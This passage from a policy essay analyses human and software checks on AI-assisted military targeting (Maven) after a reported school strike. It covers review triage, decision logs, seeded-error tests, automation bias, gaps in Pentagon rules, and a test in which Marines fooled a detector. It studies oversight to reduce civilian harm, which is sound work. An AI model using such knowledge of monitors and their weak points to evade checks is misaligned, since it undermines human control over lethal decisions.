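Target production has sped up much more visibly than checking. Stanley (2026) testified to the House Armed Services Committee that the time CENTCOM needs to synchronize targeting had fallen from weeks to hours, which he credited to an eightfold rise in daily AI data use and a fourfold rise in users. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told Newsweek that militaries mainly use these systems to generate as many potentially valuable targets as possible. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), former officials suggest that the people behind the systems may be unable to keep up.

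Much of the review can be done before a war. The United States had been building target lists for Iran for decades, and 42 people could review 10,000 fixed targets in about ten days. They would then have to recheck only the targets where something had changed.

During a campaign, a command can also allocate review time by risk. If 200 of 1,000 targets have old records or homes nearby, reviewers could spend an hour on each of those and 10 minutes on each of the rest. That would take about 333 hours, compared with 500 if they spent 30 minutes on every target. The saving is worthwhile only if the targets are sorted accurately, so the command should put some of the seeded errors in the low-risk group.

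### Logs and outcomes

In March 2026, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether anyone had used AI, including Maven, to identify the Minab school as a target, Air Force Times reports. With a good log, the Pentagon could answer that in minutes. For each target, the log would store the software version, the database entry and images as they stood at the time, what the screen showed, every warning and who dismissed it, the reviewer's first estimate, and the final decision with its reasons. If the staff used a language model, it would also store their question and the full answer.

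A log mainly lets an investigator tell whether an error came from a bad record, a bad model or a bad decision. It doesn't catch errors before the launch, though people may take more care if they know their name will appear beside a warning they dismissed. Storing the log costs little compared with paying staff to read it. One way to test a log is to give an outside analyst a few old cases and ask them to explain each decision from the log alone.

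Comparing casualty estimates with outcomes can reveal that a tool is consistently wrong, provided that investigators also examine strikes nobody complained about. This work is slow and expensive, and it comes too late to help the first victims of a bad tool. The database that would have helped with these comparisons has lost its funding.

Outside researchers have made a cruder comparison for Somalia, where the military tried early versions of Maven. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, found no evidence for advocates' claim that AI targeting reduced harm or improved accuracy. Airwars published the same investigation as *Maven's dawn*. A rise in deaths does not show that the software caused it, because the pace of strikes and the rules for approving them can change over the same years. The military has the records that could separate these causes,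 and advocates who say the software saves lives should ask it to use them.

### The civilian-harm offices

The 2022 action plan assigned some of these checks to permanent staff. According to ProPublica, about 200 people worked on the program, including roughly 30 at the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. Crootof puts the number hired at about 166, and the difference may reflect existing employees who took on the work.

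Long before a strike, they mapped where civilians lived and moved, and they were supposed to check and update the no-strike list. Some also studied past mistakes. According to notes by the former adviser Wes Bryant, Admiral Frank Bradley ordered "comprehensive lookbacks" at harmful strikes while leading the Joint Special Operations Command, and used the findings to require changes.

After the cuts, most commands had at most one adviser left, former staff told ProPublica. Officials cannot formally close the center without Congress. *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program*, in Army Times, reports that the Pentagon sent Congress a proposal for a repeal in May 2025. Representative Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, told the Army's leader, "You are in violation of the law right now on civilian harm." Senator Elizabeth Warren and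 nine other lawmakers made a similar complaint in July 2026, according to The Intercept.

Just Security reads the inspector general's report as showing that the Pentagon is violating federal law and its own policy. The Joint Staff says the department is meeting its legal duties. Some critics doubt the inspector general's independence from the administration, and the center's former chief of harm assessments called the report a "whitewash", according to The Intercept. These critics object that the report was too lenient, so their complaints give no reason to doubt the failures it found.

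It is less certain that a full staff would have saved the school. Former staff say that work on the no-strike list would have begun months before the war. That is plausible, but the wrong entry also went uncorrected in 2023 and 2024, when the program was growing. People who map civilian life can catch what a database omits only if their command sends them to the right place and someone enters their corrections.

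### What the rules require of a tool that only advises

The Pentagon's best-known rules on military AI cover autonomous weapons. The 2023 edition of Directive 3000.09 defines these as systems that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The directive requires realistic testing and designs that let people exercise appropriate levels of judgment over the use of force. Senior officials must review many of these weapons before development and again before use.

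A tool that recommends targets to a person falls outside that definition because the person decides. It therefore doesn't need the special senior review, though the general rules on targeting, software testing and responsible AI still apply. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 said that the person's approval may not be enough when AI shortens the time available to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

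Even the rules on autonomous weapons are mostly policy, which is easier to change than law. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, told Congress in June that federal law does not clearly stop AI weapons from selecting and killing a person without real human control. Tsotniashvili warns in Small Wars Journal (2026) that the executive branch can reinterpret, waive or quietly revise Pentagon directives without Congress.

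The rules for buying software could fill part of the gap. To test this, Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, devised a hypothetical AI program that combines images, radar and intercepted signals to recommend targets, then traced it through the planning documents that the Pentagon requires for major software. They did the same for a conventional flight-planning program. They rated guidance "explicit" where the rules give a program office direct instructions, and "partial" where relevant guidance exists but leaves important details to the office.

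| Concern | Rating for the targeting program | What the office may lack |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Explicit | Nothing essential, if it finds the separate guidance on AI |
| Data | Partial | Minimum standards for the origin, labeling and versions of training data |
| Security and traceability | Partial | A record linking each release to its data, model and settings |
| Updates | Partial | A set point at which falling performance requires retraining or fresh approval |
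| Human oversight | Partial | A formal review of whether people can override the tool |

The existing rules were generally sufficient for the flight planner, so the gaps come from what is different about AI. Because there is no record of releases, investigators might be unable to tell whether a targeting failure came from a software attack, corrupted training data or a compromised model. Lugo and Davis also warn that an office may treat a major change of model as an ordinary update. This is a practical concern for Maven, now that other companies have agreed to supply models in place of Claude.

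One analyst assigned all the ratings, and the study covers only the written rules for the planning stage. It shows where an office could go wrong, but a well-run program may already do more than the rules require. Lugo and Davis recommend a separate track for AI within the software rules, with required documentation of data and set triggers for retraining and reapproval. A command could also require every new model to pass the same seeded-error tests as the last one, plus some that its developers have never seen.

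### Central Command's changes after Minab

CENTCOM responded to the strike partly by using more AI. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* summarizes a September 2026 Bloomberg report on the changes. CENTCOM worked with Palantir and the Pentagon office that runs Maven on dozens of modifications. Besides re-examining intelligence and flagging inconsistencies, the software can now help analysts work out whether a building is military or civilian. CENTCOM also added more open-source intelligence and strengthened the procedures for refreshing planned targets before anyone authorizes a strike.

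Using open-source intelligence is the most promising change because it can contradict the database. Refreshing targets could also have caught the Minab error if reviewers had used new evidence. The public summary does not say whether a flag stops a strike or is only advisory, and it gives no figures for missed errors or false alarms.

Pentagon officials say that Maven cannot correct outdated information in the official databases. The analysts responsible for a record therefore have to correct it when an error flagged in Maven is confirmed. Otherwise, other commands and planners working without Maven will continue to use the wrong entry. CENTCOM could record how many days pass between a confirmed flag and a corrected entry.

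### AI as a checker of human work

Software is well suited to some of this checking because it can compare every entry on a list with every available image and listing, including the tedious ones, and repeat the work each week. Crootof notes that the 2022 plan included instructions to use AI to reduce risk to civilians.

Albergotti reports that reviewers requested a computer-vision comparison of old and new images only when something looked odd. Running the comparison on every target would catch cases where nobody had noticed anything odd.

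A checker that can only raise doubts also does less damage when it is wrong than a tool that proposes targets. If it misses a school, the target goes ahead as it would have without the checker, unless reviewers have become less careful because they expect the software to warn them. Their care matters because, in a list with 5 wrong targets, reviewers who catch 40 percent let 3 through.

- If the software independently catches 80 percent of errors and the reviewers keep working as before, 0.6 wrong targets get through on average.
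- If the reviewers stop looking altogether, 1 gets through, which is still better than 3.
- If the software catches only 30 percent and the reviewers' own rate falls to 10 percent, 3.15 get through, slightly more than without the software.

A good checker is valuable even if people come to rely on it, but a weak one can make things worse. A checker also has to keep catching errors when an enemy tries to deceive the software. Crootof recalls a military test in which Marines evaded a detector trained to recognize them by somersaulting, hiding under a cardboard box or imitating a fir tree.

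### The objections

A mobile launcher that stays in place for 20 minutes will be gone before a 30-minute review ends. That delay is a good reason to exempt some urgent targets from the slower checks, but not a building that has stood in the same place for years. A rule that stops the process when imagery is old should also rarely affect a moving target, since the crew is usually watching live video.

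Holding fire can get soldiers killed, and critics of the 2022 program told ProPublica that more oversight "could have a chilling effect" on commanders who need to adapt quickly. They also argued that the laws of war and existing procedures already protect civilians. However, most of these controls enforce existing rules, and a named officer can still override a stop in an emergency. Attacking the wrong building also leaves the real threat in place. Crootof cites research on special operations in which missions succeeded more often as the rate of civilian harm fell. Better intelligence could explain both trends, but the finding is still evidence against the idea that protecting civilians must weaken a force.

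An enemy who knows exactly what triggers a stop could fake the trigger, for example by painting a playground beside a barracks. The military can keep the triggers secret and still give full logs to inspectors with security clearances. It could also publish how many seeded errors its reviewers missed, because that figure reveals nothing about any one target.

The most serious practical objection to the map comparison is false alarms. Reviewers would see about 12 sound targets flagged for every real error, and after a few dozen flags they might start clearing them without looking. A command can reduce the problem by raising flags only when two outside sources contradict the database, but it will then miss more schools. It can also plant known errors among the flags to check whether reviewers are still reading them.

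### The most useful check at each step

If a command can afford only one additional check at each step, these are the strongest candidates.

| Step | Most useful check | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | A second analyst identifies the target without seeing the tool's label | Evidence that misleads both |
| Validation and vetting | Comparison with recent evidence from outside the target database | A change too recent for any source to show |
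| Function code and no-strike list | Automatic comparison with public maps and listings, followed by correction of the record | A site that nobody has mapped |
| Age of imagery | An automatic stop that only new imagery or a named waiver can clear | A recent image that someone misreads |
| Hazard area | Seeded errors in which a building is visible in the image but missing from the map | Types of building that the test left out |
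| Choice of weapon | An automatic stop if the weapon, fuze or aimpoint changes after the estimate | Explosives hidden at the target |
| Casualty estimate | A second estimate recorded before the tool's figure appears | People whom neither the analyst nor the tool can detect |
| Approval | A log of the expected advantage, dismissed warnings and time spent on review | A bad judgment that someone has documented well |
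| Post-strike assessment | Comparison of estimates with outcomes in a random sample of strikes | Harm at sites that investigators cannot reach |
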